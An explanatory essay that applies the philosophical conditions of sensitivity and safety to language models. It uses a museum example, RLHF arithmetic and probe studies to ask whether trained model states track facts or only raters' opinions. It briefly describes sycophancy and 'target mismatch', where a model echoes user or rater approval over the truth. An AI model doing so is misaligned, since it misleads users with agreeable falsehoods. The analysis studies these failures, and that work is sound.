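# Counterfactual sensitivity and safety conditions as tests of whether model states track truth

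## Facts, rater opinion and model states

Sensitivity and safety are two conditions that philosophers have placed on knowledge. A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false, and safe if the person could not easily hold it and be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) treats both as ways of expressing the idea that knowing something involves believing it in a way that responds to its truth. Robert Nozick called this truth-tracking and built a theory of knowledge on sensitivity and a companion condition. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nozick, Robert (1938–2002)* (1998) explains that a belief that is true by accident does not count as knowledge on his theory, because in some similar situation the person would hold the same belief and it would be false.

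Philosophers wrote these conditions for people, but they also apply to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers train these models partly by having people compare answers and moving the model towards the ones they prefer. In this training, the facts affect the model's answers through the raters' opinions about them. When the model gives a true answer, it may do so because the answer is true or because the raters thought it was. Both explanations predict the same answer as long as the raters are right.

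Suppose the fact is that a museum is shut on Mondays. Raters, who score the model's answers, have read this in a guidebook and believe it. Their belief is rater opinion, a term that also covers any automated system standing in for them. When a tourist asks about Monday, the model answers that the museum is shut. That answer is part of the model's state, which is whatever the model outputs or encodes as true about a claim.

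The term "model state" avoids the dispute over whether language models have knowledge or beliefs. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and reports a survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists, who disagreed about when a model knows something. On one of the definitions, a model that answers "shut" and then offers the tourist a Monday ticket doesn't know the closing day, because its beliefs don't cohere. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs". *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as conditions for calling anything inside a model even belief-like. Sensitivity and safety require less than any of these accounts, only a state that represents something and could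 have been different. For example, one can ask whether a thermometer would have read lower in a colder room without assuming that it has beliefs.

### How training shapes a state

In pretraining, the first stage of building a chat model, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. If most pages about the museum give Monday as its closing day, the model learns to predict "shut", and it would learn the same thing if the pages were wrong. Lopez-Paz (2026) argues in *Against All Likelihood* that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth, since a falsehood becomes likely text if enough people repeat it. Text still carries some information about the world, because people wrote much of it after observing, measuring and correcting each other. Reynolds (2026) argues in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that a model can inherit the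 effects of those corrections if they survive the selection of text and the training. Dense propaganda can leave equally lasting traces.

Preference training comes next. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the standard recipe. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score. In the usual version the scores have to satisfy

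chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying far from where it started. The ideal solution has a simple form. The new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × score),

where β sets how hard the training pushes.

In the museum example, suppose the pretrained model gives "shut" a probability of 60% and "open" 40%. Raters, trusting their guidebook, choose "shut" in 88 of 100 comparisons, which puts the gap between the two scores at about 2. With β at 1, training raises the probability of "shut" to about 92%. Whether the museum is actually shut on Mondays can affect that result only through the text behind the 60% or through whatever led the raters to choose as they did. If the museum had been open on Mondays and both of those influences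 had stayed the same, the result would still have been 92%.

Preference training doesn't always make a model give the raters' answer. If the pretrained model had given "shut" a probability of 0.1%, the same training would have left it below 1%. Shapira and colleagues derive the general result that the shift nearly vanishes when the starting model is already confident. They also contrast preference training with settings where a program checks the answers, as unit tests check code, so the reward depends directly on whether the answer is correct. Such a program is rarely available for questions about opening hours.

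A model that follows its raters' approval is tracking a real fact about a group of people. Reynolds calls the resulting failure "target mismatch", in which the model can match approval very closely while its assertions grow less accurate. The raters' opinion is also distinct from the user's. If a tourist writes that the museum is surely open on Mondays and the model gives in to that opinion, it shows sycophancy, which is agreement with a user's view even when that view is false. Raters can cause sycophancy by rewarding agreement, whatever they themselves believe about the museum's hours.

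### Reports and internal states

A model state can be either a report, which is what the model outputs, or an internal state, which is what its activations encode. Activations are the numbers that the model computes, layer by layer, on the way to an answer. Researchers read internal states with a probe, a small classifier that they train to detect a property such as truth from the activations.

A model's answer and its internal state can differ because raters score only the answer. Training might in principle change the museum answer to "shut" while the activations still encode "open". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. This is another source of mismatch, since a model may answer "shut" without qualification when its activations do not settle whether the museum is open.

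Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that a model's activations can carry information about validity that its answers lack. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and each of the others had been made invalid by a single change of meaning. The model answered YES every time, so its answers were right exactly half the time and did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. A probe on its activations, tested on logical structures absent from the probe's training, ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 96% of the time.

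The raters did not cause this, since the model already leaned towards YES before instruction tuning. Its output scores for YES and NO ranked the conclusions correctly about 89% of the time, but all the scores fell on the YES side of the threshold. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a sibling model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores almost disappeared.

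The gap looks larger in factual recall. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book, to measure how often a scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. Scores from a probe did better than scores from the model's output probabilities in all three models tested. The average relative improvement was 40%, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Reports and internal states therefore need separate tests, though neither study shows that preference training caused the gap between them.

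### When fact and opinion disagree

The museum is either shut or open on Mondays, and the raters believe one or the other. That makes four combinations.

| The museum on Mondays | What raters believe | A state that follows the fact | A state that follows rater opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | Shut | "Shut" | "Shut" |
| Open | Open | "Open" | "Open" |
| Open | Shut | "Open" | "Shut" |
| Shut | Open | "Shut" | "Open" |

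The last two columns differ only where the raters are wrong, so even a thousand more museums whose hours the raters have right would not help answer the question.

Testing a model on a single case where raters are wrong can still mislead, because the model may give the same answer every time. A model that always answers "shut" seems to follow opinion when a museum is open but raters believe it is shut, and seems to follow the facts when the museum is shut but raters believe it is open. Testing both cases shows that its answer is fixed. The model that answered YES 1,200 times was likewise right about every valid conclusion only because it gave a fixed answer.

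Much of the research on truth inside models uses cases where everyone agrees on the answer. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), an influential study of how activations separate true statements from false ones, used simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". It distinguished truth from what is likely to appear in training text but, as the paper acknowledges, did not try to distinguish true statements from widely believed ones. A probe that sorts such statements perfectly may therefore be detecting either truth or common opinion. The same doubt applies to the probe results on logic and factual recall, since a careful rater would presumably mark the same answers correct.

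### Counterfactuals and close possibilities

Disagreements gathered from many museums show a pattern across cases, whereas sensitivity and safety are claims about a single state and what would have happened to it if things had been different. Philosophers call such claims counterfactual conditionals, and they behave differently from ordinary "if" sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the Kennedy assassination. Since somebody killed Kennedy, we can accept that if Oswald didn't kill him, someone else did. The claim that someone else *would have* killed Kennedy if Oswald hadn't is much bolder.

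The museum example gives a similar pair of conditionals. If the museum isn't shut on Mondays, the guidebook is wrong, because the copy on the shelf lists it as shut. But if the museum *hadn't been* shut on Mondays, the guidebook probably wouldn't have been wrong, because its publisher would have printed different hours.

On the received view, as Kment states it in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, "if p had been the case, q would have been the case" is true when q holds in all the closest possible worlds where p holds. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been. The closest worlds are those most similar to the actual one, with some respects of similarity counting for more than others. In the museum example, a close world where the museum opens on Mondays might have a different staff rota and a different sign on the door, but the city, the laws of physics and the working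 habits of the model's developers would be the same. A world where the museum opens on Mondays because a war has moved it to another country is too different from the actual one to matter.

Which similarities count depends partly on context. The philosopher W. V. Quine asked what Caesar would have done had he been in charge in Korea. He would have used the atom bomb if we hold fixed the weapons of the Korean War, or catapults if we hold fixed Caesar's own. Adding a condition can also make a true counterfactual false. A dry match would have lit if somebody had struck it, but not if somebody had struck it in a room without oxygen.

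### The fixed-opinion test

Rater opinion can play the same role as the oxygen. If the museum had been open on Mondays, the guidebook would have listed the right hours, the raters would have believed them, and training would have favoured "open", so the model might well have given that answer. The fixed-opinion test checks whether the state would change if the museum were open on Mondays but the raters still believed it shut. A model can pass without this added condition on rater opinion and fail with it, and whether the condition is fair is disputed.

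The reverse test changes the raters' opinion and keeps the fact fixed. For example, the museum stays shut, but a misprint in the guidebook convinces the raters that it is open. The question is whether the model's state would still be "shut".

Let S(fact, opinion) be the state that results from a given fact and a given opinion, with everything else held as steady as possible. The actual state is S(shut, shut). The fixed-opinion test compares it with S(open, shut), and the mirror-image test compares it with S(shut, open). A state that follows only the fact changes in the fixed-opinion test and stays the same in the mirror-image test. A state that copies rater opinion does the reverse. If a model always answers "shut", its answer changes in neither test, so staying the same in the mirror-image test counts in a state's favor only if the state also changes in the fixed-opinion test. Some states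 change in both tests, as when a model answers "shut" only if the museum is shut and the raters agree.

The invented numbers from the training example can be applied to both questions, assuming the model gives the more probable answer. Suppose the raters instead choose "open" 88 times in 100. The probability of "shut" then falls from 60% in the pretrained model to about 17% after preference training, so the model's answer changes from "shut" to "open" even though the museum's hours are the same.

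The result of the fixed-opinion test depends on what other people would have written. If the museum had been open on Mondays, visitors would have posted about their Monday visits, and the model would have learned from some of those posts in pretraining. Suppose the posts had brought the pretrained model to 90% for "open". The raters, still choosing "shut" 88 times in 100, would lower that to about 55%, and the model would narrowly favor "open". If the posts had brought it only to 80%, the raters would lower that to about 35%, and the model would wrongly tell the tourist that the museum was shut.

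## The sensitivity view: the state must change when the fact does

On the sensitivity view, a model that would have answered "shut" whatever the museum's hours does not track them, however often its answer is right. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged chapter of his 1981 book, gives four conditions for a person S to know a claim p:

1. p is true.
2. S believes p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe p.
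4. If p were true, S would believe p.

Condition 3 is sensitivity, and philosophers now call condition 4 adherence. A true belief that meets both of them tracks the truth.

Adherence requires more than that p is true and S believes it. Nozick compares it to a photon that goes left. The photon may have gone left by chance, so the fact that it did does not settle whether it *would* go left if emitted. In terms of possible worlds, adherence requires S to believe p in the close worlds where p is still true but small things are different. Sensitivity concerns only the closest worlds where p is false, so S's beliefs in more remote ones make no difference.

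We can apply the conditions to a trained model by replacing "believes p" with "represents p as true". Condition 3 then requires that the model's state would not have been "shut" if the museum had been open on Mondays. The fixed-opinion test is a stricter version, because the raters still believe that the museum is shut. Condition 4 requires the state to stay "shut" through small changes that don't affect the museum's hours. The mirror-image test, where a misprint convinces the raters that the museum is open, is an instance of condition 4 if such a misprint could easily have happened.

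### Dependence without a cause, and causes without dependence

A simpler third condition would be that the fact is part of what causes the belief. Nozick rejected it, partly because it fits mathematical and ethical knowledge badly and partly because nobody had specified the right kind of causal connection. Necessary truths also cause problems for sensitivity, though different ones.

A fact can also cause a belief that isn't sensitive to it. This happens when two causes are at work and either would have been enough, or when a back-up cause would have produced the belief if the first had failed. In either case, the person would have held the belief without the fact.

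The invented museum figures contain a case like this. The pretrained model already favoured "shut". Suppose this was because visitors had found the doors locked on a Monday. The raters' preference was also enough to produce "shut", and it did so even when posts about Monday visits had brought the pretrained model to 80% for "open". A researcher who traced the model's answer to the visitors who found the doors locked would have found a real causal link between the museum and the answer. But if the museum had been open and the raters' opinion had stayed the same, the model would still have answered "shut".

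Back-up causes can also be a problem for sensitivity. In one of Nozick's examples, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would still have believed he was well. She plainly knows that he is well, yet her belief fails condition 3. Barrington (2020), in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, compares her case to one in which a rock breaks a window just before a bird would have flown into it.

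Nozick's solution was to hold the method constant. The revised condition 3 requires that if p were not true and S used method M to form a belief about whether p, S would not believe p by that method. Condition 4 changes in the same way. If the grandson had been sick and the grandmother had looked at him, she would have seen that he was sick, so her belief passes.

A chatbot with a search tool could be in her position. Suppose it reads on the museum's website that the museum is shut on Mondays. If the museum had been open every day, the website would have had no page about closing days, and the chatbot would have relied on an outdated guidebook in its training text and still answered "shut". Its answer fails the simple condition but passes the revised one, though the second result depends on what counts as the same method.

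### The Ford, the barns and the newspapers

Edmund Gettier showed in the 1960s that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. In the example Nozick uses, two people are in his office. He has good evidence that one of them owns a Ford, but only the other, a stranger, actually owns one. His belief that somebody in the office owns a Ford is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge. The belief is insensitive because if nobody there had owned a Ford, his evidence about the first person would still have led him to believe that somebody did.

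Raters can be right in the same lucky way. Suppose their guidebook confuses the museum with another one across the square, and both happen to be shut on Mondays. The raters then train the model to give a true answer. If the museum had been open, the guidebook would still have described the other one, and the raters would still have believed the museum was shut. We therefore don't need to stipulate that rater opinion stays fixed. The stipulation only matters when the raters' belief depends on the fact.

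In the barn case, Henry drives through the countryside, sees a barn and believes it is a barn. Normally he would know that it is, but this region is full of papier-mâché copies that he could not tell from the real thing. Some philosophers held that a person knows something if he can rule out the relevant alternatives, but they had trouble saying when a papier-mâché barn becomes relevant. On Nozick's account, it is relevant if the object would or might have been a copy had it not been a barn. In this region it might have been, and Henry would have been fooled. If all the copies are in another country, he may well know that he is seeing a barn.

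Raters also catch some falsehoods more easily than others. If the museum weren't shut on Mondays, it might be open every Monday, which plenty of people would notice and write about. Or it might be open only on the first Monday of the month, which raters with a guidebook would probably miss. Whether the model's answer is sensitive depends on which possibility is closer.

In Gilbert Harman's newspaper case, a person's belief is sensitive but fails adherence. A dictator is killed and the first editions report it. Later every newspaper and broadcaster in the country falsely denies it, and everyone who hears the denials either believes them or becomes unsure. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. The dictator's death caused this belief, and he would not have held it otherwise. But if he had heard the denials, he would have believed them. A model would be in the same position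 if its developers had collected its training text the day before a false correction spread.

The philosopher Saul Kripke turned this case against adherence. He considered the longer claim that the dictator is dead *and* that the reader has seen an uncontradicted report of it. Whenever this claim is true, the reader hasn't met a denial, so he believes it. The reader therefore seems to know the longer claim without knowing its first half. Adams and Clarke, in *Toward Saving Nozick from Kripke*, reply that he knows neither. A reader who is wary of a state-run newspaper might not have believed a true report, and one who believes whatever it prints would have believed a false one. The second half of that reply is weak, since a state-run newspaper would hardly announce the death of a dictator who was alive.

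### The person in the tank

Nozick's most useful case for thinking about raters is a person who floats in a tank, oblivious to everything around him, while operators stimulate his brain. The operators make him believe that he is floating in a tank and having his brain stimulated.

The man's belief that he is in the tank is true, and it meets the causal condition because the stimulation that produced it is part of the fact he believes. It also meets the sensitivity condition, because he wouldn't believe he was in the tank if he weren't. Yet Nozick denies that he knows where he is, and few readers will disagree.

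He fails the adherence condition. His belief depends on what the operators choose, and they could have chosen any belief, including that he was not in a tank. His being in the tank does not ensure that they give him a true belief. In a world very close to his own, he is in the same tank but they have chosen a different belief for him.

A chatbot can be in almost the same position. Suppose a user asks whether people rated its answers during training, and it says yes because raters rewarded that reply. The answer is true, and the fact helped cause it, since without raters there would have been no reward. Suppose also that an unrated model would have answered differently, so the answer is sensitive. But if the developers had told the raters to reward a denial, the chatbot would have denied that people had rated its answers.

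The model's answer about the museum fails the sensitivity test. The man in the tank passes only because making his belief false also removes the operators. If they had made him believe that a museum was shut on Mondays, he would have gone on believing it after the museum started opening on Mondays. The model would likewise keep giving its answer, because opening the museum does not remove the raters. A claim about the model's own training is therefore a bad test of whether its states depend on facts, since the state can pass sensitivity while the raters control it completely.

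The raters are only partly like the operators. In the museum example, their preference was enough to change the model's answer from "shut" to "open" although the hours had not changed. But they can't produce any answer they like, because their choices barely affect a model that starts out confident. Such a model would pass the mirror-image test, but perhaps only because its confident answers are hard to change, since a false answer would be just as hard to change if the model were equally confident in it.

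Raters also usually try to find out what is true. In the tank story, nothing connects the operators' choice of belief with the facts, which is why the world where they choose differently is so close. If the raters phoned the museum this morning, they could not easily have believed that it was open, and their choices give the model information about the museum. If they half remember a guidebook, they could easily have believed something else, and the comparison with the operators is fair. So whether the model is like the person in the tank depends on how firmly the raters' opinion was tied to the truth, not just on whether they shaped its answer.

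The comparison also fits a model's reports better than its internal states. The operators set the man's belief directly in his brain, whereas raters score only the model's outputs.

### Knowing one thing and not what follows from it

The verdict in the tank case depends entirely on adherence. In *Saving Sensitivity*, Topey thinks there is compelling reason to deny that adherence matters to knowledge, citing Kripke and Ernest Sosa among others. He also wants to give sensitivity a different role, as a proxy for the kind of responsiveness to the facts that keeps a true belief from being a lucky coincidence. A proxy helps because responsiveness is hard to define directly, while philosophers understand counterfactuals comparatively well.

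A test of a trained state uses sensitivity in much the same way, as a proxy for tracking truth. A proxy can still be useful despite counterexamples that would refute a definition, provided the tester knows where it fails.

The best-known objection starts from a consequence that Nozick accepted, which is that knowledge is not closed under known entailment. This means that a person can know one thing, know that a second follows from it, and not know the second. In Nozick's example, he knows that he is awake and sitting on a chair in Jerusalem. If this were false, he would be standing up, or asleep, or in some nearby town, and he would not believe it. Being in Jerusalem entails not being in a tank on Alpha Centauri with operators feeding him the experience of Jerusalem. But on the sensitivity view he doesn't know that he isn't in that tank, because if he were, he would still believe that he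 wasn't.

Nozick thought this result was correct and used it to answer the sceptic. He agreed that we can't know we aren't in the tank, but denied that we therefore know hardly anything else. He argued that any account on which belief varies with the truth will have this result. Whether a belief varies with the truth depends on what the person would believe if the claim were false, and two claims can be false in very different circumstances even when one entails the other.

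Many philosophers find this consequence unacceptable. Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, discusses how strange it sounds to claim to know that you have hands while admitting that, for all you know, you are a handless brain in a vat. He also sets out a formal problem. Nozick allowed that someone who knows p can come to know "p or q" by inference, and that knowledge carries over between logically equivalent claims. So someone who knows "I have hands" can infer and know "I have hands or I'm not a handless brain in a vat". Since anyone with hands isn't a handless brain, this is equivalent to "I'm not a handless brain in a vat", which Nozick said nobody knows, so his account is inconsistent as written.

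Some accounts keep both sensitivity and closure. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* (Adams, Barker and Clarke, 2017) applies the sensitivity condition to a person's reasons. A boy at the zoo knows from an animal's looks that it is a zebra, and he infers that it isn't a wildebeest. His reason is that it is a zebra, which it wouldn't have been if it had been a wildebeest, so he knows the conclusion too. On Topey's account, an inferred belief inherits its responsiveness from the belief that supports it. Both repairs make some knowledge suspiciously easy to get. Fred Dretske, who defended a view close to Nozick's, thought it obvious that a visitor can't learn that the zebra isn't a cleverly disguised mule just by inferring it from "that's a zebra".

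For a trained state, failure of closure limits what a pass proves, but it is no reason to drop the test. "The museum is shut on Mondays" entails "it is not the case that the museum is open on Mondays while the raters believe it is shut". A model's state may be sensitive to the first claim, because the raters would have noticed if the museum had been open, but it may well be insensitive to the second. The second claim is false only if the museum is open while the raters believe it is shut, which is the situation in the fixed-opinion test. So a model can pass the ordinary test and fail the fixed-opinion test for the same reason that Nozick can know he is in Jerusalem without knowing that he isn't in the tank. Borrowing a repair for closure from the theory of knowledge would do harm here, because the model would then pass on the one case nobody had checked.

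### The red barn

Kripke's red barn case is more damaging. In this version of barn country, all the real barns are red and none of the fakes are. In Topey's telling, the fakes are green, and a traveller sees a red barn in a field where someone would have put a green fake if there had been no real barn. Her belief that it is a *red barn* is sensitive, because a green fake would not have looked red to her, but her belief that it is a *barn* is insensitive, because she would have taken the green fake for a barn. On the simple condition, she can therefore know that it is a red barn without knowing that it is a barn.

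Adams and Clarke answer that the traveller forms both beliefs by the same method, which relies on the look of a red barn. If there had been no barn in the field, she would not have formed the belief that there was one by that method, so she knows both things. They respond to the complaint that they have invented a "red-barn method" to rescue the theory by citing sticklebacks, which pick out their rivals in the mating season by a red spot.

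This restores closure, but Alspector-Kelly thinks it should be restored by denying that the traveller knows either claim. Most people judge that a traveller surrounded by convincing fakes doesn't know she is looking at a barn, and the paint doesn't change that if she doesn't know it matters. Topey agrees that her belief about the red barn is sensitive but not properly responsive to whether there is a barn.

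This objection counts against sensitivity as a test of a trained state, because a model can pass for the wrong reason. Suppose the city orders some museums to shut on Mondays and publishes a reliable list of them, which raters check. For all other closures, the raters rely on a guidebook that is often wrong. One museum is shut by city order. Without the order, it would have been open, but the guidebook would have listed it as shut for cleaning. The model's answer "shut by order of the city" is therefore sensitive, but its plain answer "shut" is not, because the model would still give it if the museum were open. A tester who asked only the more detailed question would credit the model with tracking the museum's hours when it tracks only the list.

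Unlike Kripke's traveller, testers can fix this problem because they can choose the false case. They can paint the fake barn red. In the museum example, they can test a case where the museum is still on the city's list but is open on Monday. If the model still answers "shut by order of the city", it passed the first test because of the list.

### The rubbish chute

Sosa's objection concerns beliefs about things the person hasn't observed. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his apartment building and a few moments later believes that it is in the basement. The chute is well maintained and has never failed, and he knows this. Surely he knows where the bag is. But if it weren't in the basement, it would presumably have snagged on the way down, and he would still believe it was in the basement. If knowledge requires sensitivity, people seem to lack much of the inductive knowledge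 we ordinarily think they have.

Kelly Becker and Sherrilyn Roush (who states her own tracking condition in conditional probabilities) reply that Ernie knows only that the bag is *very likely* in the basement. Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, finds this implausible because we ordinarily think we know that the sun will rise tomorrow, not just that it probably will.

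Other defenders, including Troy Cross and Kevin Wallbridge, deny that the belief is insensitive. They argue that a snag is a remote possibility because the chute is so reliable. If the bag weren't in the basement, the more likely reason would be that Ernie had been busy and never dropped it, or that the chute was closed for maintenance. In either case, he wouldn't believe the bag was there.

Barrington has a case where this kind of reply fails. An official authorises a nuclear strike that wipes out a country, and he concludes that his friend Frank, who was there, is dead. Nobody knows it, but a person could have survived the strike by standing on his head wrapped in tin foil, with a mouth full of tomato juice, humming the birthday song. Altering Frank's last minute is a smaller change to the world than cancelling the bomb, which would bring back an entire country. So in the closest world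 where Frank is alive, he survived by standing on his head in tin foil, and the official still believes he is dead.

Zhao shows that the reply about the chute also depends on where the condition mentions the method. One version considers the closest world where the bag isn't in the basement *and Ernie uses the same method*. His method includes seeing the bag go down the chute, so in that world the bag has snagged, and his belief fails the test. The other version considers the closest world where the bag isn't in the basement, then asks whether he believes by the same method that it is. In that world he never dropped the bag, so his belief passes.

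The second version is too lenient, though. Suppose the grandmother's eyesight is so bad that she can't tell a sick person from a healthy one. If her grandson had been sick, her family would have lied to her and she wouldn't have relied on her eyes, so her belief that he is well passes the test even though it is true by luck. Zhao concludes that no fixed placement of the method handles every case.

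The stricter version is the better choice for a tester, who doesn't need one placement that matches every intuition about knowledge. It requires the model to answer by the same method in both cases, so a model with the equivalent of bad eyesight can't pass by switching to another source. But many well-founded states will fail it. A model's answer about this Monday, for example, is a prediction from text that its developers collected some time ago. If the museum had begun opening on Mondays last week, a model without a search tool would still answer "shut", even if its raters had been careful.

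Such a failure doesn't show that the model follows its raters, because the model would have failed in the same way without them. To learn whether the raters are responsible, a tester has to change the museum's hours early enough for visitors to have written about the new hours, then compare the model before and after preference training. If the pretrained model changes its answer to "open" and the preference-trained model still answers "shut", preference training has removed a dependence on the fact.

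## The safety view: the state could not easily have been false

On the safety view, a state is safe if it is not false in nearby cases where the model forms it in the same way. Errors in remote cases do not count against it. For example, a model without a search tool might answer a question about a museum's hours this Monday. The answer is insensitive because the model would miss a change made last week, but it is still safe because museums seldom change their hours and the answer could not easily have been wrong.

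The condition has three main defenders, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares their versions:

- Ernest Sosa: if S were to believe p, p would be true.
- Timothy Williamson: if S knows p, S could not easily have been wrong in a similar case.
- Duncan Pritchard: S's belief stays true in most nearby worlds where S forms it in the same way, and in all of the very closest ones.

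Sosa and Williamson allow no false belief in any close world, whereas Pritchard allows a few as long as they are not in the closest worlds. Suppose the museum might have opened on Mondays for a summer exhibition, and the raters would have missed the notice. If that world is close at all, the model's answer is unsafe for Sosa and Williamson, but Pritchard could still call it safe. Sosa's version counts only false beliefs in p itself, while Williamson's also counts false beliefs in similar claims that rest on similar grounds.

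On all of these versions, a belief can be safe even if the person could easily have failed to form it. Someone who sees a car coming down the road can have a safe belief that it is approaching, even if she might easily have been looking at a squirrel instead and formed no belief about the car. Safety therefore has no counterpart to adherence, and a model's answer can be safe even if the model would often have output "I don't know" instead.

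### Two conditionals that do not contrapose

Sosa's version looks like sensitivity turned round. Write B(p) for "S believes p" and □→ for "if it were so that …, it would be so that …". Then:

sensitivity: not-p □→ not-B(p)

safety: B(p) □→ p

Each comes from the other by contraposition, which means swapping the two halves of an "if" sentence and negating both. In elementary logic this never changes whether the sentence is true, but with counterfactuals it can. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, Boris stays away from a party because Olga is there. It is true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. The contrapositive, "if Olga had not gone, Boris would still not have gone", is false because he would have gone if she had stayed away.

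Sensitivity and safety test a belief in different worlds. To test sensitivity, we find the closest world where the claim is false, however remote, and check whether the person still believes it there. To test safety, we check whether the belief is false in any nearby world where the person holds it. Piller's *Beware of Safety* explains why we have to check more than one world. When someone has a true belief, the closest world in which they have it is the actual one, so every true belief would count as safe if we checked only that world.

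Neither condition implies the other. The model's answer about this Monday is safe but insensitive. The encyclopedia uses a case from Alvin Goldman to show that a belief can also be sensitive but unsafe. Mary believes that her temperature is 38°C because her unreliable thermometer happens to show the right reading. In the closest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief is sensitive. In another close world, she reads the thermometer and forms a false belief, so her actual belief is unsafe. Safety is the better test here, because the fact that her son would have interrupted her is a poor reason to say that Mary tracks her temperature.

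### Induction, lotteries and the sceptic

The usual argument for preferring safety uses the case of Ernie, who drops a bag down a rubbish chute and believes it is in the basement. His belief seems insensitive, but it is safe because nothing could easily have stopped the bag. Pritchard (2012) adds in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* that if the chute had a snag on which the bag could very easily have caught, Ernie's belief would be unsafe, and we would no longer be tempted to say that he knows where the bag is.

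Whether a belief is safe depends on how much the world would have to change for it to be false, not simply on how probable that is. Pritchard (2012), in *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology*, imagines two people with losing tickets in a lottery with odds of a million to one. Lottie concludes from the odds that she has lost, while Luttie reads the result in a reliable newspaper. Luttie seems to know that she has lost and Lottie doesn't, even though a misprint is surely more likely than a win. Lottie would have been wrong if a few coloured balls had fallen differently. Luttie would have been wrong only if someone at the newspaper had entered the wrong numbers and several careful editors had missed the mistake, which is a bigger change to the world.

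Sensitivity also separates Lottie from Luttie, so the lottery alone does not favour safety. John Greco argued that the lottery is even a problem for safety, because a safety condition strict enough to exclude Lottie may also exclude Ernie. Pritchard replied that we should tolerate no error in the very closest worlds and gradually more in more distant ones. Similarly, a person is luckier to survive a bullet that misses by inches than one that misses by several feet.

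Suppose two teams of raters are each wrong about one museum in 10,000. The first copies opening hours from a website where one entry in 10,000, picked at random, is false. The second phones every museum and has a colleague phone again, so it goes wrong only if both calls do. A model that copies the first team is like Lottie, and one that copies the second is like Luttie. Both teams have the same error rate, so we can't tell from it whether a model's answers are safe.

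Safety also allows a simpler answer to the sceptic. Nozick had to accept that he didn't know he wasn't in a tank on Alpha Centauri. On the safety view, he can know this as long as the worlds where he is in a tank aren't close, and closure is preserved. A sceptic won't grant that those worlds are remote. John Hawthorne thinks theories like this are better at explaining how a confident person's ordinary beliefs can be knowledge than at reassuring someone who really worries about being a brain in a vat (*John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology*, 3:16 AM).

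### Raters who could not easily be wrong

A safety theorist can treat the fixed-opinion test the same way as the tank. Suppose the raters phone the museum every week, check its website and compare notes, so that they could not easily be wrong about its hours, and the model just copies their opinion. In every nearby world the raters are right, so the model is right too, and its answer is safe.

The same answer fails the fixed-opinion test, because the model would repeat any mistake the raters made. But the raters would be wrong only if the phone calls, the website and their colleagues had all misled them at once, and safety theorists don't consider worlds that remote.

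If the raters only half remember a guidebook, the model's answer is unsafe, though the model itself may work in exactly the same way.

This verdict is acceptable to a tourist, who will get a correct answer, but it doesn't help a developer find out whether the model would ever correct its raters, because safety leaves out the cases where the raters are wrong.

The verdict also depends on how broadly we describe the method. Copying raters may be safe if the method covers only museum hours, but not if it covers every topic, since raters could easily be wrong about medieval tax law. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Williamson accepts that safety faces it. He prefers very narrow methods and counts seeing a dachshund and seeing a wolf as different grounds for belief. But if methods can be that narrow, a tester could make almost any true answer count as safe by describing its method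 in enough detail.

### The room that follows the thermometer

Pritchard himself denies that safety is enough for knowledge. In his best-known case, Temp judges how warm a room is by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken, and its readings fluctuate at random within a range. But whenever Temp looks at it, a hidden helper uses the thermostat to make the room's temperature match the reading.

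Temp's beliefs are always true and could not easily have been false, so they are safe. Yet he doesn't seem to know the temperature. Pritchard argues that Temp's beliefs have the wrong "direction of fit", because the room's temperature changes to match the thermometer reading instead of determining it.

Switching to sensitivity may not help. Pritchard describes a similar case in which a man predicts the weather by flipping a coin and a friendly demon makes the weather match. Pritchard considers the man's beliefs both safe and sensitive. Both conditions compare beliefs with facts across possible worlds, and beliefs can match the facts in all of those worlds without being formed in response to them.

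Suppose a model in Temp's position picks the museum's closing day at random. The director, tired of complaints from tourists, then closes the museum on whichever day the model names. The model's answer is safe, but it does not track which day the museum closes.

Temp's problem with direction of fit does not arise with careful raters. The museum sets its hours, the raters find out what they are, and the model copies the raters. A tester could distinguish this arrangement from the director's by changing the museum's hours. With careful raters, a retrained model would give the new hours, whereas the director would change the hours back.

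Temp is right because of his helper, just as the model is right because of its raters, so it is unclear whether either deserves credit. Pritchard therefore requires, in addition to safety, that the person's own abilities deserve significant credit for the true belief. Hawthorne objects that this condition has trouble with testimony. If a friend works out a sum and tells him the answer, he can know it even though he has done little more than notice that she isn't joking. If that is enough for knowledge, a model that copies careful raters might also know things. If it isn't, people know much less than they think, since they learn so much from each other.

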